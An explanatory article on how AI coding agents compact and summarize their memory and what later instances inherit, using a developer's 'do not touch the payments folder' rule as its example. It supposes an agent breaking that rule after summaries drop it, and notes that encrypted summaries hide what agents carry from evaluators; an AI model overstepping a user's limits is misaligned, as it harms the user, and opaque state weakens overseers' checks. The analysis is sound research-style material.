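# What AI agents pass on when their memory is summarized

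## What a later instance of an agent receives

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command. Companies and researchers use agents for programming, research and office work that can last for hours or days. Long tasks produce more text than a language model can read in one call, so the program shortens the record of the work along the way, usually by having the model write a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. A copy of the agent started later similarly begins from whatever notes, files and summaries the earlier copies left.

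In both cases, the later agent inherits only part of the earlier agent's record and acts on what it has. If summaries lose prohibitions more often than goals, for instance, agents' behavior could change over a series of summaries without anyone choosing the change. Most direct measurements of this loss date from 2026, while the theory of transmission comes from older work in information theory, cultural evolution and evolutionary biology.

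A developer might ask a coding agent to spend several days moving an online shop's code to a new database library. On the first day she types "do not touch the payments folder". On the third day, a later instance of the agent finds a failing test, and the easiest fix is to edit a file in that folder. Whether it makes the edit depends partly on whether it received her instruction.

### The agent loop and the context window

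Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, defines it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context that the model sees. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular coding agents share. The harness keeps a list, the agent's internal state, which starts with tool descriptions and the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions about the agent's role and operating rules. When the user sends a message, the harness adds it to the list, sends the whole list to the model and adds the model's response. If the response requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result and calls the model again with the updated list. When a response requests no tool, the harness shows it to the user and waits for the next message. A single user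 message can lead to dozens of model calls.

The harness has to resend the list because a language model is stateless. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so a team of programmers needs a store of decisions and session summaries that agents read at the start of a session and update at its end.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model's context window is the hard limit on how many tokens it can take in per call. Tool results fill it much faster than conversation does. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user's request takes 45 tokens, the four source files the agent reads to fix the bug take 6,900, and one test run takes 1,200. These figures are illustrative, but the proportion explains why a sentence like the developer's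 is such a small part of what a summary has to cover.

A long task can outgrow even a large context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds a piece of software from scratch, produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. The models in the study had windows of 400,000 tokens (GPT-5.3-Codex) and about one million (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The November 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists the million-token window for most of the company's current models and adds that compaction works the same way at the larger limit. It can also help to shorten the record before it reaches the limit, because a model reasons less well as its input grows, an effect researchers call context rot. Tirmazi and colleagues therefore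 distinguish the hard window from a smaller effective window.

### Successors and lineages

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context. A successor is an instance that continues from the record an earlier instance left. A lineage is a chain of instances, each starting from the record of the one before.

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a shorter version, usually a summary. To the user it looks like an interruption in one continuous session, but the model's next call contains only the short version and whatever the harness adds to it. The agent after a compaction is therefore a successor of the agent before it. When Salle and colleagues had their harness compact at 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, so one task could produce a lineage of more than twenty instances.

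Starting a new copy of an agent, like summarizing its memory, raises the question of what text passes from one instance to the next. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a workspace for long-lived teams of Claude Code agents. When a session stops, the agents' processes end and their contexts are lost. The paper calls compaction "a softer form of the same loss" because a summary can blur an agent's role, current task and outstanding commitments.

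Compaction and the start of a new session differ in how much information they preserve. During compaction, the model can still read the full history while it writes the summary, so a passing remark may survive. At the start of a new session, the model doesn't reread the old conversation, so the remark is lost unless an instance wrote it to a file or the user reopens the old session. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests this boundary with two isolated sessions. It withholds the first session's transcript from the second and tracks the files that could carry a claim across: a user profile, a memory file, or a reusable procedure the agent wrote for itself.

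Agents also start other agents, and the designer chooses how much memory to pass on. *When Child Inherits* (2026) distinguishes copies that inherit all of the parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. All three occur in practice. A subagent in Claude Code, which handles a piece of work in a separate window, normally starts without the parent's conversation, while a fork starts with a copy of it. *Forage V2* (2026) describes a harness that, when an agent's session fails, first tries to salvage the work the agent wrote to disk. If that doesn't work, it starts a replacement from a summary of the failed agent's steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that keep no memory across sessions, including the widely used OpenHands. Others let the model write lasting instructions for later sessions.

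The instance that encounters the failing test on the third day could result from several compactions, a new session, a fork or a replacement after a crash. The developer would probably call the instance "the agent" in every case.

### What all successors share and what differs between them

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state at step *t* into four parts, (*M*, *C*, *T*, *W*). *M* is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *C* is the text that conditions the model: system prompts, stored memory, worked examples, written procedures and user profiles. *T* is the set of tools, and *W* is the architecture that connects the parts. The division between *M* and *C* matters most for inheritance because changing the weights takes further training and cannot be reversed precisely, whereas anyone can add, edit or delete a line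 of text.

In ordinary use, an agent's work doesn't change the model's weights, so all successors running on the same model share them. They also share the system prompt, because the harness puts it at the start of every call. Lineages differ in the rest of the text they receive: the project's files, notes from earlier sessions, summaries, and records retrieved by search. However, an operator can switch models or revise the system prompt between sessions, and Lin and colleagues also study agents that retrain their own weights.

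A later instance of an agent can receive a good deal through text alone. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model that has no memory of its own between sessions. A program adds a document to every session. The document contains a fixed statement of identity, a list of values and six responses copied word for word from real sessions. The program also retrieves relevant records of past sessions, and neither step changes the model's weights.

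*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test that helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of what the model receives. The test used nine coding tasks, each of which required the agent to follow one particular rule. The same rules file was delivered in eight ways, and each combination was run four times. Swapping the model made no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both running in OpenAI's Codex harness, obeyed eight of the nine rules in every run. Changing what reached the model mattered far more. Claude Code looks for a rules file named CLAUDE.md, and when the file was renamed AGENTS.md, which the harness did not load in this test, obedience on three of the rules fell from four runs in four to none. (Current versions of Claude Code do load AGENTS.md by default when a project has no CLAUDE.md.) Four runs per combination is very few, but a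 fall from four to zero on three separate rules is unlikely to be noise.

In the same results, the model obeyed a rule about one system function in all four runs without any rules file, so that habit came from training and the text added nothing to it. The model broke another rule, which a note in the file marked as highest priority, in all 32 runs, however the researchers delivered it. Receiving an instruction is therefore neither always necessary nor always sufficient for following it.

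A heritable trait is a behavior that can differ between lineages and that a successor shows because of what its predecessor passed on. Staying out of the payments folder is an example, because the model's weights contain nothing specific to that folder in that shop's code. Every copy of the model avoids the system function anyway, so that behavior is not a heritable trait.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a lineage by an inherited behaviour *f*, the probability that an individual chooses one action over another. In the payments case, *f* would be the probability that an instance edits the folder when an edit there would fix its problem. The developer's sentence should push *f* close to zero on the first day, and the question is whether *f* is still there on the third day or has drifted back to the value it would have had without her sentence.

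Her rule is also an acquired trait, which the first instance picked up while working. Lo and Zhao use the term Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian theory of inheritance, for evolution in which individuals pass on what they have learned. An agent that hands its notes to a successor fits that description. It is a separate question whether summarization also selects among traits in the biologist's sense, so that some become more common because their carriers leave more successors. Descent is easy to follow when agents inherit text. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent received a mutated copy of an existing agent's prompt, so the researchers could trace the final population back to its founders.

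### The routes by which text arrives

Text reaches a successor in one of three ways. The harness can copy it unchanged, a model can summarize it, or it can stay in storage until the successor searches for it or opens it. The developer's sentence could reach the successor in any of these ways, depending on where it was on the first day. The table shows what happens to it in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation.

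| Where the sentence sits | After a compaction | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md at the top of the project | The harness inserts the whole file again | The harness loads the whole file |
| MEMORY.md, the agent's own notes | The harness inserts the start of the file again | The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first |
| A separate note that MEMORY.md points to | Absent until the successor opens the note | Absent until the successor opens the note |
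| CLAUDE.md inside the payments folder | Absent until the successor works with a file there | Absent until the successor works with a file there |
| A chat message and nowhere else | Present only if the summary restates it | Absent |

The developer may not know that the wording of her request can decide where information is stored. According to the same documentation, if she asks the agent to "remember" something, the agent saves it in its own notes, while if she asks the agent to add it to CLAUDE.md, it goes in the file that the harness loads in full. A plain remark may stay in the conversation, although the agent can also decide to note it down. Reopening the old session is an exception to the last row, since it brings back the old conversation, but only as the latest compaction left it.

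Even the safest method in the table gives a later instance only text. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context that the model reads, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and advises users who need to block an action to write a hook, which is a script that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides. A stored note also helps only if the agent retrieves it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best retrieval system included only 79% of a project's shared memory in the first recall of every related task.

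Salle and colleagues point out that, in any harness, a successor can recover a task's goal and progress by rereading the files that earlier instances wrote, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation. In the payments case, the half-converted shop code makes the job fairly obvious by the third day, and an instance with a poor summary could work out most of the rest from the files. But the payments folder looks the same whether someone has forbidden changes to it or the agent has not got to it yet. If anything, it looks like unfinished work because it still uses the old library.

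### Why agents carry the summary forward

Harnesses commonly keep the full log. Claude Code, for example, writes every message and tool result to a file on the user's machine. Making a fresh summary from that log each time seems natural, since it could include whatever the current task calls for.

Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost of summarizing a long history before answering a user's question. Their example is a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history on Claude Fable 5, which has a one-million-token window. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so reading the history costs $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5, for a total of $13 before the model begins its answer. At about 65 tokens per second, writing the summary also takes about 26 minutes. Providers discount input they have processed recently, but this doesn't reduce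 the cost or delay of the output. Reading an existing 100,000-token summary would cost $1.

A harness could save money by going back to the log only when the window fills up again. Each query would cost less, but the log would keep growing. If each compaction covers 700,000 tokens of new work, the log holds seven million tokens by the tenth compaction. Reading it would cost $70 and fill the window seven times over, so no single call could summarize it. Compacting the previous summary together with the new work takes 800,000 input tokens each time, or $8, however long the project lasts.

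According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor all carry the summary forward. The saving comes with two constraints. First, the compactor, the model or algorithm that writes the summary, has to finish before the next request arrives, so it can't choose what to keep based on what that request will need. For example, nothing on the first day indicates that a test in the payments folder will fail on the third. Second, each later compaction works on a state that already contains the output of earlier ones. If the first summary leaves out the developer's sentence, the second compactor has no copy to restore it from, although her exact words are still in the log on disk.

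## How context compaction replaces a history with a summary

When the history reaches a set size, most harnesses request a summary from a model and start a new context from that summary and any text they copy unchanged. The details differ between harnesses, and they determine whether an instruction such as "do not touch the payments folder" reaches the next instance in the developer's own words or only if the model restates it.

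### When compaction starts

The harness regularly compares the number of tokens in use with a limit. Salle and colleagues put the usual limit at 90–95% of the context window. Codex compacts at 90% by default, according to *Codex compression/compaction* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), a third-party analysis of its published code. Users can lower this limit but not raise it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, reserves part of the window for the model's output and compacts when the history exceeds the rest, according to the code analysis in *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025). Outside estimates for Claude Code differ, with badlogic giving about 95% in December 2025 and a later guide by Proxify giving about 83.5%. Anthropic may have changed the limit in between, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

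Some designers have their agents start compacting much earlier. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, compacts at half the window by default (*Context compression and caching*). Anthropic also offers compaction as a service to developers who build their own agents, and AWS's *Compaction* lists its default limit as 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a million-token window. Starting early keeps the context small but requires more frequent summaries. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) ran the same work under several limits and counted 15 compactions at a limit of 16,000 tokens and two at 96,000. At the lower limit, the smallest of the models they timed spent 62% of its running time on compaction.

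Codex checks the limit before it processes a new user message and again whenever the model requests another tool call. In coding sessions collected by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, tool activity triggered 82.5% of Codex's compactions and 67% of Claude's. The developer in the payments example would therefore probably be away from the keyboard when the harness shortened the record, and couldn't review the summary before the agent acted on it.

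Occasionally the history is too long even for the summary call. With models from companies other than OpenAI, Codex then removes the oldest item and retries until the request fits. The model writes the summary without the removed items, which come from the start of the session, where people tend to set ground rules. With OpenAI's own models, Codex removes tool outputs and other text that the harness generated, starting from the end of the history.

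### What the summary prompts request

Outside OpenAI's own models, Codex adds its summary prompt to the end of the history as a new user message and sends everything to the model that has been doing the work. The prompt calls for a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task" and lists four things to include:

- progress so far and key decisions
- important context, constraints or user preferences
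- the remaining steps
- critical data, examples or references

It ends with an instruction to be concise.

OpenCode's prompt, as badlogic quoted it in December 2025, similarly covers finished work, current work, the files involved, next steps, technical decisions with their reasons, and "Key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". A prompt that Reddit users attributed to Claude Code overlaps with it almost completely. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI requests a structured snapshot in XML, a format that labels each part of a text. UK AISI's *Compaction* documents the equivalent feature in Inspect, the software that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes for testing models. The feature's default prompt covers the task, its current state, discoveries, next steps and "context to preserve".

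Developers also copy prompts from one harness to another. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer describes adopting the prompt attributed to Claude Code for a company's in-house agent, mainly because it already existed and seemed good enough. The in-house agent's summaries will probably omit whatever that prompt tends to omit.

The prompts from Codex, OpenCode and the Reddit post all mention constraints, but they leave the model to decide which requests are "key", which context is "important" and which preferences "should persist". None of them requires a complete list of the user's prohibitions or the user's exact wording. A model writing a concise summary of forty converted files could reasonably treat a single sentence about leaving a folder untouched as a detail.

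Users and operators can change the summarization prompt. Claude Code's manual command, /compact, accepts extra instructions, so the developer could ask for a summary that focuses on her restrictions. Codex lets users replace the prompt in its settings. In Anthropic's service for developers, according to AWS, custom instructions replace the default prompt entirely, so an operator whose prompt only mentions preserving code changes loses any instructions the default had about constraints. Inspect lets an operator add instructions and keep the default.

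Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had no automatic compaction when badlogic examined it. Instead, the user states the goal of the next piece of work, and a second model extracts the relevant parts of the conversation into a new one. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a constraint that a compactor must choose what to keep before it knows the next request, and Amp's method partly avoids this. It would still have lost the developer's sentence, because nobody starting the third day's work would state a goal mentioning a failing test that no one had seen yet.

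### What the harness copies word for word

With models from other companies, Codex supplements the summary by copying the user's most recent messages into the new context, up to a total of 20,000 tokens. The user's request in Anthropic's sample session took 45 tokens, and the allowance would hold more than 400 messages of that length. The developer's sentence would survive several days of ordinary conversation. But a few long error logs or specifications pasted into the chat could use up the allowance, and Codex drops the oldest messages first. The original version of the feature, which OpenAI added in September 2025 in a change titled *feat: context compaction*, carried over all of the user's previous messages.

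After a compaction, Claude Code instead re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, according to Anthropic's documentation. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. The agent loses rules for particular folders at compaction because the harness loaded them as part of the history. The agent could have found most of the re-read text on disk again, but it still depends on the summary for the user's chat messages.

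OpenCode warns the summarizer that the summary "will be the only context available when the conversation continues". In Salle and colleagues' experiments, which used OpenCode, a rule in the user's first message stayed in the agent's context after a compaction only if the summary repeated it.

| Harness | When it compacts | What happens to users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with other companies' models | 90% of the window | Codex copies the most recent ones, up to 20,000 tokens |
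| Codex with OpenAI's models | 90% of the window | OpenAI's server can return some unchanged, but OpenAI's guide gives no rule for which |
| Claude Code | Outside estimates range from 83.5% to 95% | They survive only through the summary |
| OpenCode | When the history leaves too little room for output | They survive only through the summary |
| Gemini CLI | A percentage that the user can set | Unclear |

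The entry for Gemini CLI is unclear. Tirmazi and colleagues group it with harnesses that rely purely on a generated summary, but they put Codex in the same group, and two separate readings of Codex's code found the rule for copying user messages. So their grouping doesn't settle whether Gemini CLI keeps any messages.

Inspect's summary method keeps the system prompt and the input messages that set up the task, and summarizes only what follows. An agent tested with this method keeps its original instructions word for word, while the same model in Claude Code or OpenCode would depend on a summary to restate anything it had learned from the chat. A test could therefore make an agent look more faithful to its first instructions than it is in everyday use. The effect depends on the settings, because Inspect's recommended configuration uses the model provider's own compaction where one exists.

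### The fresh context and the next round

When Codex compacts a history for another company's model, the new history consists of the copied user messages followed by the summary. The harness also supplies current information about the working directory and permissions. It puts a fixed introduction before the summary, which begins "Another language model started to solve this problem" and continues with instructions to build on that work and avoid repeating it. This wording presents the agent before compaction as a different agent, even though the same model usually wrote the summary.

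Codex stores the summary as a message from the user. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. A statement that the model made in passing on the first day had the assistant's rank, but if it goes into the summary, it returns with the user's rank. The fixed introduction identifies the text as another model's work, which may limit the effect, but a mistaken claim such as "the user approved changes to payments" would have the same rank as the user's real instructions.

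By default, Anthropic's service for developers puts the summary into a special block and, on later requests, drops every message before that block, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns word for word, and another that writes the summary in the background while the agent keeps working. Keeping recent turns helps an agent finish what it was doing, but doesn't help it follow an instruction from two days earlier.

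At the next compaction, Codex recognizes the old summary by its fixed introduction and leaves it out of the messages it copies, so the old summary's contents reach the next instance only through the new summary.

Over several rounds of compaction, Codex copies the user's words exactly until the allowance runs out, but it rewrites the agent's own conclusions each time. If the agent discovered that a certain test fails whenever the payments service is offline, that discovery lasts only if every new summary includes it. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

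### Shortening a history without summarizing it

Summarizing takes a lot of compute, so harnesses often try a lighter method first. The most common is to clear old tool results, the bulkiest part of the record. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, OpenCode works backward through the history, keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The tool's name and the details of the request remain, so the agent can see that it read a certain file and can read it again. OpenCode does this only when it would free at least 20,000 tokens. *Claude Code compaction deep dive v2.1.68*, by sam-saffron-jarvis, describes a similar step in Claude Code that clears only old tool results, and a variant that uses notes already stored during the session. Inspect clears old reasoning before tool results, and by default it keeps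 the three most recent tool results.

Clearing tool results leaves the developer's instruction untouched and postpones the summary that might omit it. *Building an internal agent* reports that discarding old tool responses whenever the agent ran out of context worked poorly on its own. A later version of the agent compacts its context when the window is 80% full and saves the old context as a file it can search. The engineer who built it considers the result good enough to leave alone, but gives no measurements.

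Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish compactors that select from those that generate. A selecting compactor keeps some of the original items and discards the rest. Their examples include clearing tool results, LangChain's function for dropping old messages, and programs that delete individual words judged to carry little information. A generating compactor can write anything, including text that appears nowhere in the history.

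A compactor that selects whole messages can lose the developer's sentence but cannot change its meaning. A generated summary can also soften it to "avoid payments changes where possible" or turn a temporary restriction into a permanent one. Selecting individual words is riskier than selecting whole messages, because deleting "not" from her sentence would reverse its meaning.

Compaction can vary in what the summarizer sees, which model writes the summary, and whether the full history is kept. A harness may remove the model's earlier reasoning before requesting the summary, leaving only the visible conversation and tool calls. If the agent's reason for avoiding a folder appeared only in its reasoning, the summary can record the avoidance but not the reason. A harness may also have a smaller, cheaper model write the summary. Salle and colleagues tested removing the reasoning and using Claude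 Haiku 4.5 to summarize for larger models, and found that each change lowered scores for some models and made no difference for others. It may also write the full history to disk before compacting and tell the successor where to find it, as the in-house agent does. Nothing is then permanently lost, but the successor has little reason to search for a rule it doesn't know exists.

### Compaction by the model's own choice, and by training

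A fixed limit can interrupt an agent in the middle of a delicate change. Salle and colleagues describe several systems that give the model more control. SelfCompact, a harness by Li and colleagues (2026), lets the model decide when and how to compact. Context-Folding lets an agent branch off to handle a subtask, then fold the steps into a short summary when it finishes. A model that chooses when to compact can wait until a piece of work is complete and there is less unfinished detail to describe. It also has more influence over what its successor inherits, so its summarizing habits matter more.

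Developers have also begun to train models for the task. Cursor, the code editor company, trains its Composer model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to a score for the outcome. The model summarizes its work during training, so it practises continuing from its own summaries. ReSum instead fine-tunes a separate model to write summaries and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the agent to reasoning from them.

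Training should improve summaries in whatever respect the score measures. If the score rewards only finished tasks, a summary earns more for preserving the next step but nothing extra for preserving the developer's restriction, unless breaking that restriction lowers the score. Salle and colleagues' description of Composer and ReSum doesn't make clear whether their scores include such a penalty, so preserving the restriction may go unrewarded, and anyone assessing a trained summarizer would need to check.

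### Summaries that outsiders cannot read

With OpenAI's own models, Codex no longer produces a summary that the user can read. According to Bolin, an early version compacted when the user typed a command, and the resulting summary was an ordinary message. Codex now automatically sends the history to an OpenAI service once it passes the limit. The service returns a replacement history that includes an item with encrypted content, which Bolin describes as preserving "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". OpenAI's guide for developers calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In the code that sam-saffron-jarvis examined, Codex stores an empty string in place of the summary's text. Tirmazi and colleagues, however, describe Codex's method as identical whichever model it runs. Bolin's account comes from inside the company and agrees with the code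 analysis, so Tirmazi and colleagues seem to be mistaken, at least for the versions of early 2026.

Part of the record stays readable after compaction. In OpenAI's example, the compacted conversation includes the user's request in plain text next to the encrypted item. According to the guide, the new context can include items retained from the old one, and tools that a developer introduced partway through a conversation survive repeated automatic compaction inside the encrypted item.

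Some customers don't allow OpenAI to store their data, so each request must carry everything the model needs. Bolin explains that the company already encrypts the model's private reasoning for this reason. The customer's program holds the encrypted text and sends it back, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. The compaction item has a field with the same name as the one that holds the encrypted reasoning, which suggests it works the same way. The item may well contain ordinary prose, since OpenAI's guide refers at one point to the model producing a "summary". But Bolin's phrase about latent understanding leaves room for something else, and outsiders cannot check.

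Researchers usually measure retention by reading a summary and counting how many of the original instructions it still contains. They can't read an encrypted item, so they can only compare what went in with how the new instance behaves. The developer could ask the new instance to list its restrictions, but the list might omit one it would follow or include one it would ignore. A better test is to give the new instance a reason to edit the payments folder and check whether it does.

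Published retention figures need careful reading for the same reason. Salle and colleagues tested OpenAI's models inside OpenCode with a prompt for a readable summary, so their results may not describe what OpenAI's own service passes on when the same models run in Codex. Inspect keeps the complete original messages whatever compaction method it uses, so an evaluator can always see the starting material. However, its recommended configuration prefers the provider's own compaction. With OpenAI's models, that produces a state the evaluator cannot read, whereas Anthropic's service returns the summary in its compaction block.

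The difference also affects the programs that display an agent's work. Agent Client Protocol's *Session compaction*, a proposal for a common format between agents and such programs, notes that some agents let users view the summary, while others provide less. The proposal would add a standard way to report that a compaction has started and finished, and would make showing the summary optional.

### How much summaries vary

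Cim and colleagues tested how summaries change as the history grows, using four open-weight models of 8 billion to 120 billion parameters and two question-answering datasets, one of Wikipedia passages and one of long conversations. As the input grew from about 2,000 to about 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from 981 to 3,015 tokens, which reduced its length from 48% of the input to 3%.

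Changing the prompt from "concise" to "very detailed" hardly changed the length of the summaries. Given a fixed input of about 4,000 tokens, the models wrote roughly 400 tokens when asked for one sentence and 600 when asked for three paragraphs. Cim and colleagues suggest that models learn a typical summary length from their training examples and write summaries of about that length regardless of the input. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results.

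If larger models behave similarly, Tirmazi and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a fresh summary is too high, because their example assumed 100,000 tokens of output. At the same prices and speed, a 3,000-token summary would cost about 15 cents and take less than a minute to write, while reading the 800,000-token history would still cost $8. The argument for carrying summaries forward would then depend almost entirely on the cost of reading the history.

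To measure consistency, Cim and colleagues had each model summarize the same input ten times with the same prompt. They measured the spread in summary length by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With 4,000-token inputs, it ranged from 20% to 34% across the four models. With 96,000-token inputs, it was 43% and 69% for the two gpt-oss models and 85% and 172% for the two Llama models. A value above 100% in ten runs probably means that one or two summaries were far longer than the rest. The increase was uneven, and the model that reached 172% had a spread of only 26% at 64,000 tokens.

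The content also varied more. Cim and colleagues converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. Summaries of the same input had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 at 4,000 tokens and 0.47 to 0.62 at 96,000.

These models are smaller than the ones behind current coding agents, and the inputs contained no programming work, so the exact figures may not carry over. The similarity score also reflects the overall meaning of a text, so two summaries could score close to 1 even if only one of them mentions the payments folder. Still, the experiment varied only the randomness in the model's choice of words, and the results differed considerably. Two copies of an agent that start from the same history and compact separately can therefore inherit different records. Finding a rule in one summary shows that the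 rule can survive, but repeated runs are needed to find out how often it does.

Cim and colleagues instead divide the history into blocks of a few thousand tokens and summarize them in parallel. Each call receives the conversation up to and including its own block, with that block marked as the part to summarize, and the harness joins the results in order. More blocks produce more text, so the operator can control the summary's length, which prompts had failed to do. A history of 96,000 tokens in blocks of 4,000 would yield 24 short summaries, and the developer's sentence would compete for space with the rest of its own block instead of with three days of work.

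## How tiered memory and reflection decide what is kept and read

Compaction reduces everything a successor will know to one short text. Many agents can also write to files or databases outside the context window and search them later, which researchers call tiered memory. The developer's sentence about the payments folder can also reach the third day this way if the agent writes it to the store, later edits leave it there, and a search retrieves it when an instance is about to change the folder.

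*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, bases its history of the field on three systems from 2023: MemGPT, Generative Agents and Reflexion. Most current designs combine parts of them.

### MemGPT's layers

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems. A computer can run programs larger than its fast memory by moving data to and from the disk as needed. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and outside databases as the disk, and gives the model functions for moving text between them.

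The text the model sees on each call has three parts. The system instructions, which the model can't change, explain how the memory works and which functions it can call. The working context is a fixed-size block for key facts about the user and the agent's persona. Text enters this block only when the model adds it with a function call. The message queue contains the recent history, including tool calls and their results, and its first entry is a summary of older messages that no longer fit.

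Two stores sit outside the context window. Recall storage is a database where the harness automatically saves every message. Archival storage holds text of any length that the model chooses to save.

When the window reaches a warning level, for which Packer and colleagues suggest 70%, a component called the queue manager adds a message telling the model that part of the queue will soon be removed. The model can then copy important items into the working context or archival storage. At the flush level, for instance 100%, the manager removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely, where the model can search for them. Search results arrive a page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.

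The warning lets an instance that can still read the developer's exact words save them before a summary replaces them. The model has to recognize that the words are worth saving, though, and a remark from the first day may not stand out among days of tool output. If the model doesn't save them, they stay in recall storage, but a later instance has to look for them.

To test the design, Packer and colleagues used conversations of five sessions with about a dozen messages each. A separate model wrote questions that only someone who knew the earlier sessions could answer. Models without MemGPT received a summary of those sessions, while models with it could search the full history. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly from the summary and 92.5% with MemGPT. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 38.7% and 66.9%. The weaker model gained less from MemGPT, probably because the model has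 to run the searches itself.

The summaries had only about sixty short messages to cover, yet they supported barely a third of the answers. However, the benchmark favors searching because each question referred to an earlier conversation. An agent looking at a failing test in the payments folder, for example, would see no hint that the developer once said something about it.

### Reflection in Generative Agents

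Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by GPT-3.5. The system records everything a character perceives or does as a short sentence with a time stamp, such as "The refrigerator is empty", in a list called the memory stream. It deletes nothing. Since the whole list can't fit in a prompt, a formula decides which memories the model sees:

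score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

The system multiplies a memory's recency by 0.995 for each game hour since it last retrieved that memory, so recency halves in a little under six game days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it creates the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to that of the current situation, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The system rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1, and Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the prompt.

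A coding agent using this formula might fail to retrieve the developer's sentence. Suppose that on the third day the sentence scores 0.1 for recency, 0.2 for importance and 0.6 for relevance, a total of 0.9. Test output from a minute ago might score 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, a total of 2.1, and a few dozen such outputs could fill the available space. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency score, so the score stays high for memories that are retrieved often and keeps falling for those that never are.

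The importance rating is biased toward emotional memories. The prompt has the model rate how "poignant" a memory is, on a scale from brushing teeth to a breakup. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. That scale suits characters in a town, but an instruction about a folder has no emotional weight, and the system doesn't revise the rating if the instruction later turns out to matter.

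Reflection adds general conclusions to the stream. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the system gives the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three high-level questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, has the model draw conclusions and cite the memories that support them, then stores both the conclusions and the citations in the stream. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, forming a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above.

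Park and colleagues illustrate the benefit of reflection with a character, Klaus, who must name an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, he picks the neighbor he passes most often. With reflections, the model has concluded that he cares about research, so he picks Maria, who also does research. The observations behind that conclusion remain in the stream, so a mistaken reflection doesn't destroy its evidence, though it competes with that evidence for space in the prompt.

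### Lessons from failure in Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses reflection to help an agent retry a task. One model, the actor, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt using a test, a rule or a model call. If the attempt fails, another model reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do instead. The system adds this explanation to the actor's prompt for the next attempt.

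In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Reflexion had the agent reflect when it repeated the same action with the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 attempts, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks, while the agent without them stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Reflexion solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 on its own.

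Shinn and colleagues limit the memory to between one and three reflections, and in ALFWorld they keep the last three. The oldest reflections are dropped first, however useful they are. On a task that takes all 12 attempts, the agent writes 11 reflections before the final attempt but can see only three of them. A valuable lesson from the second attempt survives only if a later reflection repeats it. The limit does little harm when every attempt has the same goal. An agent that forgets a lesson can relearn it by repeating the mistake, but it can't recover a forgotten user instruction that way.

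### What Letta and Mem0 changed

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes MemGPT's lasting contribution as the idea that an agent should manage its own memory, and finds that idea in the CLAUDE.md-style files of current coding agents. Letta, a general framework that grew out of MemGPT, keeps the layered design and lets developers build agents that persist between sessions.

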